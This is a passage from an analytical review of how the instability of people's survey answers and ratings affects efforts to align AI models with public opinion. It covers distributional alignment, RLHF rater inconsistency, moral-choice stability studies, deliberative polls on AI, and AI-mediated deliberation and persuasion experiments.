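| Firm opinions | 70% | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The last column shows why a high score can mislead. A model that has no information about the public and always splits its answers evenly scores 0.89, and it does best when the answers are noisiest, because noise makes the public's distribution flatter. Something similar seems to happen with real data. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their answers to the World Values Survey matched those of an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian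 text. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to Mongolia's nearly even spread of answers, though they do not rule out that the model's views really are close to Mongolian ones. They do not say why the answers are so evenly spread. Either real disagreement or guessing could produce that spread, and the score would be the same.

Some researchers now train models to match these distributions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on OpinionQA and called the poll percentages the "ground truth". On questions the model had not seen, training reduced its average distance from the public from 0.22 to 0.13. But a single adjustment that made all its answers flatter or sharper, without changing which option came first, alone cut the distance to 0.17. About half of the improvement therefore required no knowledge of what the public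 thinks about any particular issue. The whole improvement of 0.09 is also no larger than the difference between 61 and 70 per cent on a yes-or-no question, which is the difference between matching people's answers and matching their firm opinions.

### The model's answers move too

Models' stated opinions are also unstable, which affects how well they match a poll. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, all with four answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They reversed the order of the answers, and separately had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an answer. All five models changed some of their answers, though neither change affected the meaning. The average shifts were often larger than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation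 of the differences between countries in the same data. Someone who tested a model in only one format could easily mistake a formatting effect for a cultural leaning.

Khan and colleagues also revisited an experiment in which models had to choose between outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The experiment's main findings did not hold up when the models could also say they were indifferent. Polls that leave out a "don't know" option have the same problem.

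These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. However, Santurkar and colleagues report that their overall results held when they changed the prompts and reordered the answers. Both findings can be right, because a model's answers to single questions can shift while its average over hundreds of questions stays much the same. The same may be true of the public. But a stable average offers little reassurance to a developer who cares about a specific question.

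Researchers also have to decide what counts as a model's answer. They can read off the probability it assigns to each option, have it answer many times and count the results, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tried several methods on a selection of OpinionQA questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.5 out of 100 when they counted its answers to five paraphrases of each question, and 91.7 when they asked it for percentages. Counting was at a disadvantage because five answers can produce only multiples of 20 per cent. But for a small model called OLMo-2, asking for percentages gave the lowest score of the three methods on these questions.

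Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found a similar advantage on a larger scale. They used 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini either played a member of the group 20 times or estimated the group's percentages once. The estimate was closer to the real distribution in 1,299 of 1,680 cases, and the answers the model gave when playing individuals were far too alike.

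A model that can say what the public thinks may not answer as the public does, so asking it for percentages may not be enough. Liu and colleagues told three open models to respond as a typical member of a given country, and compared the percentages they stated with the probabilities that governed their answers. On 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose. A model might state that most people in a country would agree with something, and then disagree when it answered as one of them. Its stated percentages could score well even though no user would ever see answers in those proportions. They are good evidence of what the model knows, which is enough to forecast a poll, but distributional pluralism concerns how the model answers.

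### Predicting one person's answers

Other researchers want to predict what a particular person will say, and cancellation cannot help them. If that person's answers waver, even a perfect model of the person will sometimes predict the wrong answer.

How often it must be wrong depends on why people waver. In the earlier example, 54 per cent of people have firm opinions and the rest toss coins. A predictor who knew everything about everybody would be right about all the firm answers and half of the random ones, or 77 per cent of the total. If instead everyone picks their own side 87 per cent of the time, the same predictor would be right 87 per cent of the time by always naming that side. Both publics have an instability of 23 per cent, so a researcher cannot tell from a retest which limit on accuracy applies.

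Researchers usually deal with this by comparing the model's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model the transcripts and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, the simulations matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers, while the participants matched about 81 per cent of their own. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report the result, 0.85, as the adjusted accuracy.

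The adjustment is reasonable, since it would be unfair to blame a model for failing to predict an answer that the person could not repeat. But an adjusted score of 1 does not mean that the model is as good as it could be. In the public where everyone leans, people repeat their own answers 77 per cent of the time and a perfect predictor is right 87 per cent of the time, so its adjusted score would be 1.13. The predictor does better than the person's own earlier answer because it always picks the side the person usually takes, while the earlier answer was sometimes on the other side. A model with a raw accuracy of 70 per cent would have an adjusted score of 0.91 in either public, but it would be 17 points short of the best possible result in the public where everyone leans and 7 points short in the other.

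Dividing a model's accuracy by a person's own consistency also raises the model's score most for the least consistent people. Someone who answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin will repeat about half of their answers when asked again. A model that guesses will also match about half of them, so its adjusted score is about 1. The model has predicted this person as well as anyone could, but the person had no opinions for it to get right.

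## Instability in the ratings used to train AI systems

RLHF turns people's ratings into a reward model. If a rater would have scored the same response differently an hour later, the reward model learns partly from whatever caused the difference. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. For example, personalising a model to someone whose ratings are random would only fit the model to that randomness.

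### Looking for repeats in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues tested this concern on two public sets of ratings. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the person did not see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn, which the person also rated. The second set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

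Neither team had set out to measure instability, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7 per cent were.

Many of these differences are reasonable. The PRISM search matched people's messages, and the model's answers were the same in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different answers, as they were asked to do. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought that the two requests differed in harm in four of these pairs. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, while the other asked what personal details it keeps on its pupils.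 About 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms differed in the direction that the researchers considered correct.

An appendix reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate of 19.9 per cent. The main reason seems to be that the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The 19.9 per cent comes from about 680 pairs, while the 56.4 per cent probably comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that the appendix also analyses, of which 54.9 per cent were inconsistent. A typical person's rate can also exceed a pooled rate if the most consistent people contribute the most pairs.

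Most of the 43,933 pairs in the larger pool are probably different models' answers to the same message. Four answers to one opening message make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations would produce up to about 48,000 such pairs. If so, the 56.4 per cent mainly shows how often people think one answer is clearly better than another, and should not count as evidence of instability.

### Four types of rating

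Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, each of which calls for a different response from the developer.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret it cautiously |
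| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness in the task | An answer that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | An answer that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

They propose consistency tests to tell the types apart. Rating the same item differently at different times suggests a non-attitude. If a rating changes when the item is reworded but its meaning stays the same, that suggests a constructed preference. A developer can also reverse the order of two responses to detect careless answering, or compare ratings of related items to see whether they form a coherent position.

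A rater can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both are consistent, but their disagreement may look like a conflict of values when they only differ over what the word means. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to detect this.

To classify actual ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the message, the answer and the model were all identical. They labelled 25 of these (57 per cent) non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine preference. All 44 pairs were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The pairs are also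 not all independent, since the three scores for the reply to "Hello" make three pairs.

The labels also depend heavily on the subject of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues gave the label "non-attitude" to all 18 pairs from generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, and to none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. They see this pattern as support for their types, but it largely reflects their own rule, since they labelled a pair a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about its content.

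The labels do not follow from the consistency tests. All 44 pairs involve identical items, so all failed the test meant to reveal non-attitudes, yet the researchers called 14 of them constructed preferences. Zaller and Feldman might instead see ambivalence in the two scores for the Kanye West answer.

### Answers that appear side by side

A PRISM score may also depend on the other answers on the screen. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might look perfect beside three clumsy greetings but mediocre beside a warmer one. A person who used the slider to compare answers could reasonably give the same greeting 100 in one conversation and 50 in another. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way. Kirk and colleagues warn that using the slider takes more thought than making a simple choice and adds some noise to each person's scores.

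Some of the 44 pairs may not be repeats over time. In one, a person thanked a model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to two identical replies that mentioned tips on investing money. The model probably produced the same text twice in one turn and the person saw both copies together, since it is unlikely that they typed the same thanks in two separate conversations and received the same specific reply. The different scores may show that people feel they should pick a winner when they see two answers, rather than that their views change over time.

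### Requests that differ only in wording

PluriHarms offers better evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs to be the same request in different words. On those three pairs, 16.7 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

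These pairs may not be equivalent. To create PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and then kept at most two. Two similar requests in the dataset were therefore probably written to differ in harm. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In one of those pairs, both requests ask how to take an app apart to find its weaknesses, but only the first adds "without exploiting them". In a different pair, about self-injury, the same researcher treated a stated safe purpose as a reason to expect a lower harm rating.

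For the app, 22 per cent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but these changes largely cancelled out and the average rose only from 48.2 to 49.3. For the reactor, 24 per cent changed their rating by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 because the wording pushed most of the large changes in the same direction. More raters would therefore help with the app but not with the reactor.

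Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with new wordings, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. They report an average shift of 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only about 13 per cent of participants, or two of the 15, shifted by 15 points or more.

### Noise and inattention

One objection to this research is that reward models already allow for random errors, which average out over many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that many of the errors are systematic because they depend on wording and task design, though they would welcome noise models that represent this. The reactor pair supports their reply, but the averages for the other two pairs hardly changed, which fits the objection better.

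Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who failed attention checks were excluded from PluriHarms, and that the remaining raters distinguished harmless requests from plainly dangerous ones. They also argue that inattention would not produce the link between the subject of a PRISM conversation and the type of inconsistency. This argument is weak because the subject helped determine the type. Passing an attention check also doesn't prove that someone read all 150 requests carefully. A 100 followed by a 0 is what one would expect from someone who misread a request or briefly confused the ends of the scale. Inattention is unlikely to explain all the inconsistency, but these data cannot show how much it explains.

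Li and colleagues found some evidence that the ratings are not just noise. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of 50 others. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average ratings instead. If people had rated at random, their own ratings would not have reduced the error. Some of the improvement may come only from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores, but that tendency is also stable.

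### Consistent raters are also stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer dropped inconsistent raters. For this they needed a score for each person, and PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so they used a different measure. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected if the requests were grouped at random}}.$$

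A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most people had a ratio below 1.

The inconsistency ratio is a poor measure of instability. Suppose a theme contains five requests about self-harm, ranging from a question about warning signs to a demand for methods. One rater scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and another scores them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If the two people's ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, the second will have a much higher inconsistency ratio, but may have paid more attention to how serious each request was. Li and colleagues chose requests that span the whole range of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme.

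People with low ratios rated harm 13 points higher on average than people with high ratios did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike gives too much weight to "permissive, unstable judgments". But the measure could also be penalising people who see harmless requests within a sensitive theme. The data don't show that the stricter ratings are more accurate.

Filtering would nonetheless change some majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether the majority rated it above 50. They report that removing people with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Their appendix, however, lists 17 reversals among 150 requests (11 per cent) when they kept only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 reversals when they kept only the less consistent half. The 18.6 per cent figure may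 come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 reversals, or about 19 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is the safer estimate of filtering's effect.

Even if excluding inconsistent raters is fair, a developer should know what else the filter removes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, education and politics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so the filter would not obviously silence a particular demographic group. For the same reason, the remaining raters could look representative while holding stricter views than the people who were removed.

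### Choosing between kidney patients

Studies designed to repeat questions give much clearer evidence. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) studied how people's choices about which patient should get a kidney change over time in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, but each of their studies had fewer than 50 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions about two days apart.

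Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years each patient would gain, their dependants, their drinking and their convictions for violent crime. Each session had 60 choices. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a new order each time. The features split seven to one between the patients in the easiest of these comparisons and four to four in the hardest.

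Keswani and colleagues define a person's response stability on a comparison as

$$\frac{\text{number of times the person chose their more frequent choice}}{\text{number of times they saw the comparison}}.$$

On average, people departed from their more frequent choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often on the harder ones. People look steadier by this measure than they would in a simple retest. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their more frequent choice only about 34 per cent of the time over six showings, because one patient usually comes out ahead by chance. Someone who chose Patient A in eight of ten showings would depart from that choice 20 per cent of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers, or 36 per cent, would disagree. The 20 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with the 23 per cent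 of people who changed their answers in Jenke and King's surveys, and answers to the hardest kidney choices may well be less stable than the answers in those surveys.

People's choices were also less stable when they took longer to decide and when they relied on more features. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that instability is not just random noise. But the usual reward-model formula, which assumes fixed values and random choice, also predicts more switching on hard cases. If a person's scores for the two patients differ by 2, the formula predicts they will choose the higher-scoring patient 88 per cent of the time. If the scores differ by only 0.5, the figure is 62 per cent. People probably spend longer on choices they find difficult, so the response-time result doesn't necessarily mean that thinking longer makes their choices less stable.

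### A change of mind or noise

A developer may want to ignore noise but follow a real change of mind. Response stability cannot distinguish the two. Suppose one person chooses A five times and then B five times, while another answers A, B, A, B, B, A, A, B, A, B. Both have a stability of 0.5, but the first person seems to have changed their mind and the second keeps wavering. It would help to compare how often a person's answers disagree within a session and between sessions, because noise alone should produce the same amount of disagreement in both.

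Keswani and colleagues' other measure, model stability, comes closer to detecting a change of mind. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Because two models would sometimes agree by chance, they used

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

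If the models from two sessions agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.7. Noisy choices also lower model stability, since a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ from session to session even if the person's values stay the same. This may be why people with low response stability usually had low model stability too.

In Converse's panel, answers were as closely related after four years as after two. By contrast, models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, which suggests some real change. But the correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12, so most of the variation in agreement had some other cause.

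Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, leaving 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. When they trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but its predictions were worse than the small network's for all groups. Some of this gap is unavoidable when people waver. However, in three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse for sessions further from the one used for training, as one would expect if their views were changing.

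Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier answer, the later one, an average or none of them if the person's views do change. They think it depends on why the views changed. People in the stable group came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, but their choices don't show why. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier, more careful answers. Or the practice may have helped them work out what mattered, in which case the later answers are better.

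The unstable group presents a similar problem. If these people have not yet formed a view, a developer could keep presenting cases and follow the views they eventually reach. If they are deliberately weighing many features in every case, a developer could follow their current choices but point out the inconsistencies to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Those reasons may be unreliable too. On one of three measures in their study, the people with the most stable choices gave the least accurate account of which features had influenced them, though the other two measures showed no clear difference.

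The study covered days rather than months, and its participants were members of the public with no real patient's life at stake. Two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. If those who finished were more conscientious than those who dropped out, ordinary raters' answers may be less stable than these results suggest.

### Whether filtering would improve a model

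Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8 per cent of items for each rater, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 rating task. That seems well worth the price, since planned repeats would replace accidental ones and show how often raters disagree with themselves.

Neither study shows that a model behaves better when its developer removes unstable ratings, so it is much less clear what a developer should do with the results. Keswani and colleagues tested only how well models predict people's choices. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the effect of filtering on reward models is an open question, and they accept that models trained with RLHF work well in practice. This may be because the bad ratings do little harm, because models learn the broad patterns despite them, or because the people who evaluate the models make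 the same mistakes as the people who trained them.

A fair test of removing inconsistent raters would train one model on all the ratings, a second without the inconsistent raters, and a third without an equal number of randomly chosen raters. The choice of judges would matter as much as the training. If only consistent raters judged the models' responses, the second model would have an unfair advantage because it would have learned from people who share the judges' stricter standards.

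## Experiments in which people reflect, deliberate or are persuaded before answering

A developer could try to collect better answers instead of discarding unstable ones, by giving people information, time and someone to argue with before asking. A survey could then measure considered judgments. Political scientists have done this for decades with people who actually learn about an issue, whereas Althaus simulated a well-informed public. But people also change their answers after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, so a new answer is not necessarily a more considered one.

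### A weekend in Dallas

The best-known method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. It aims to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to study it. The American poll with the most detailed results, America in One Room, gathered 523 registered voters in a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked.

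NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew a random sample of voters, balanced to resemble the electorate. The voters first rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee of people with opposing views had checked. In Dallas, they discussed the proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 13. Moderators made sure the groups covered both sides and gave no hint of their own views. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before going home, everyone filled in the same questionnaire again, in private. A control group of 844 voters answered the questions over the same period without a briefing or discussion.

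Some of the changes were large. Support among Republicans for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and their support for DACA, a programme that protects people brought into the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 per cent. Democrats moved by as much as 40 points on the most ambitious proposals for redistribution. Republicans and Democrats had started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals, and their averages moved significantly closer on 20 of these. The control group's averages hardly changed.

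The figures for people who started at the end of the scale need more caution. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. Nobody can go higher than 10, so if answers vary at random, this group's average will fall when they are asked again, even without any discussion. The party averages are safer evidence because they include everyone.

One objection is that people go along with their group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion among like-minded people drives them to extremes, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues reply that random assignment and the briefing supply arguments for both sides, and that nobody has to vote in front of the others or reach a consensus. This answers the worry about open pressure to conform, but people can still be swayed by whoever happens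 to be in their group.

### Ten months later

The new opinions mostly faded. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) scored each participant from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) by averaging their answers on the 26 polarised proposals. By July 2020, ten months after the weekend, the scores had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group. Averaging 26 answers from hundreds of people removes most random variation, so the scores moved back because opinions really changed.

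Fishkin and colleagues do not think this drift undermines the method. Its purpose is to learn what the public thinks when the arguments are fresh, and people who go home to one-sided news and a bitter election campaign can be expected to drift back. That is a good reply if a government wants advice on a decision it is about to make, but it is less reassuring for a developer whose model will answer questions for years, because even the people who reached the considered judgments may later stop holding them.

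Some effects were still present in October 2020, when participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening.

After deliberating, the participants no longer resembled the public they came from. They had been similar at the start, when they did not differ significantly from the control group on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. Fishkin and colleagues look for such a difference because they want the sample to represent what the public would think after deliberating. But a model that matched the deliberators would contradict many of the people using it, including about half of the Republicans who originally wanted fewer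 refugees. Surveys cannot settle whether it should, because that is a question about authority.

### Forums about AI

Meta has run a series of deliberative polls with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and other companies have begun to take part. The lab has also held one on government regulation.

| Date | Subject | Who deliberated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,529 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
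| October 2024 | AI agents | Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| October 2025 | A Colorado law on automated decisions | 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado |
| November 2025 | AI agents | 503 people in India and the United States |
| November 2025 | AI glasses | 319 people in the United States |

The November 2025 forum on agents, meaning AI systems that act on a user's behalf, involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Civil society groups and academics checked its briefing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones without safeguards such as the user's final approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted agents to adapt to a user's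 culture by asking rather than guessing from location or language.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that, in the forum on glasses, opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7 to 80.4 per cent. The average rating barely changed for the proposal that glasses should work out what to record but ask permission first.

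Some of the gains in support came from people who had no opinion at first. Support for glasses that record only when the user tells them to rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent, while the share with no opinion fell from 10.0 to 1.9 per cent. Among people who gave an opinion, support rose only from about 81 to 87 per cent. Developers should distinguish between these changes, because helping people form an opinion is different from changing one.

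The choice of briefing material is more worrying when a company pays for an event about its own products. In all ten national samples in the lab's figures from 2023 to 2025, the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives was higher after deliberating than before, by 1 to 12 points. People who learn about AI may tend to like it more, or the briefings and the experience of a well-run event may have made a favourable impression. An advisory committee checks the briefings and should catch obvious bias, but someone still has to choose the proposals and the committee.

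The same figures show that considered judgments go out of date. In 2023, 54 per cent of American participants saw a positive effect after deliberating. In 2025, 47 per cent did after deliberating, fewer than the 50 per cent who did before deliberating in 2023.

### How much answers move anyway

The published results on glasses compare participants with a control group only before the event, so it is unclear how much of the change would have happened if people had just answered the survey twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) checks this for Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots and an earlier one on the metaverse, held in 32 countries in 2022. The organisers of both forums had randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to take the two surveys.

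Goyal and colleagues looked at whether people kept their positions relative to one another. Take two participants and note which of them is more favourable to a proposal. If the other is more favourable in the second survey, the pair has swapped. Goyal and colleagues report a statistic called Kendall's $\tau$, from which the share of pairs that swap is

$$\frac{1-\tau}{2},$$

with ties broken at random. If everyone answered at random, half the pairs would swap.

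On a typical question in the 2022 forum, 38 per cent of pairs swapped among people who deliberated and 35 per cent among people who did not. In 2023, the figures were 34 and 31 per cent. Deliberation clearly increased swapping, because the difference was in the same direction on nearly every question. But the increase was small compared with the amount of swapping that occurred when people just took the survey again.

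Goyal and colleagues suggest that the additional swaps are a sign that people reconsidered their positions. They may be, but noisier answers would also produce more swaps. To test whether considered judgments are steadier than first answers, researchers would need to survey the deliberators again a week or two after the event, before the news has had much time to change their minds, and compare their consistency with the control group's.

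Researchers also need a control group to avoid crediting discussion with agreement that would have appeared anyway. In the 2022 forum, opinions in the control group became less spread out on 97 per cent of the questions. Opinions among people who deliberated became less spread out on 61 per cent and more spread out on the rest. Without the control group, the 61 per cent would have looked like evidence that discussion brings people together.

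Goyal and colleagues also studied discussion transcripts from a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges. They used language models to code 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average statement in a group was one unit more supportive, the group's average opinion shifted by a further 1.6 points on the 0–10 scale. For members who had said nothing on the subject, the further shift was 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups that backed up their statements with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no clear difference.

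These are correlations, and people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion. But if part of the effect is real, a person's considered judgment depends on which group they happened to join. With about 40 groups, as in Dallas, most such differences average out in the total. But a developer who wanted to know what Ruth would think after a weekend of discussion might get a different answer depending on which group she joined.

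### Briefings inside a survey

A much cheaper method is to add a short briefing to an ordinary survey. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026) surveyed 2,509 Americans from online panels in February 2026 and gave some background before many of its proposals. For example, respondents read that most workers do not get paid family leave from their employer and that a new payroll tax of 0.2 per cent on workers and employers would fund it. Of those asked, 75 per cent were in favour.

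It can be hard to separate background information from the wording of a question. In one example, respondents read that some drug companies pay competitors to delay cheaper versions of medicines, which keeps prices high. They were then asked whether to make this illegal, and 76 per cent said yes. The background explains the problem well but gives a reason for only one side. Surveys can correct this by showing arguments for both sides before asking the question, but researchers must choose the arguments and their order, and either choice could affect the answers.

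In the same survey, 77 per cent favoured a long-term visa for immigrants who had been in the country illegally for some years, had committed no crime, and would pay a penalty and any taxes they owed. Almost the same share, 76 per cent, favoured a conditional path to citizenship in Morris's poll, which had no briefing beyond the conditions. The proposals differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that a sentence or two of background produces a different kind of opinion. Almost nobody in the briefed survey declined to answer, which could mean that the background helped people decide or that the choice between "favor" and "oppose" pushed them to pick a side.

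Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people who received only the information from a deliberative poll changed their opinions little or not at all. If that is typical, briefing people before a survey is a good way to make sure they understand the question, but it doesn't replace discussion. Zaller and Feldman made people stop and think before answering and did not get steadier answers, which is another reason not to expect too much from a pause before the question. A survey organisation could test this by giving the briefing to a random half of its sample and asking everyone again two weeks later.

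### The Habermas Machine

AI can also lead the discussion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a question about British politics. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings as votes to choose a statement. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it in response.

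Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that in surveys afterwards, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

Participants' preference for the system's statements over the human mediators' was modest, and that comparison is not the only one that matters. The system selected statements it predicted people would approve of, and people may approve of a statement because it is vague. Everyone in a group also read the same machine-written text before answering again, so agreement could have increased because people understood each other better or because the text nudged them towards its position. Participants did not feel pressured,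 but this is only weak evidence against nudging, since good persuasion doesn't feel like pressure.

More recent systems help people prepare for a discussion or run it for them. Stanford's platform now manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet members to talk and steps in when people are rude. In the forum on glasses, 20 per cent of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. At the Dallas event, over 90 per cent had strongly disagreed that their human moderator did so. The two events used different questions and formats, but 20 per cent is high enough to be a concern.

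*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's help before discussing it in a group. In their groups, the distance between the most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in two other conditions. Average opinion moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. This rules out a push towards one side, but the AI could still have pushed people towards the middle, which would bring the extremes closer together without changing the average.

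### Conversations with an AI that takes sides

Other experiments set out to change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models instructed to rely on facts and evidence raised average agreement by 10.6 points relative to a control group.

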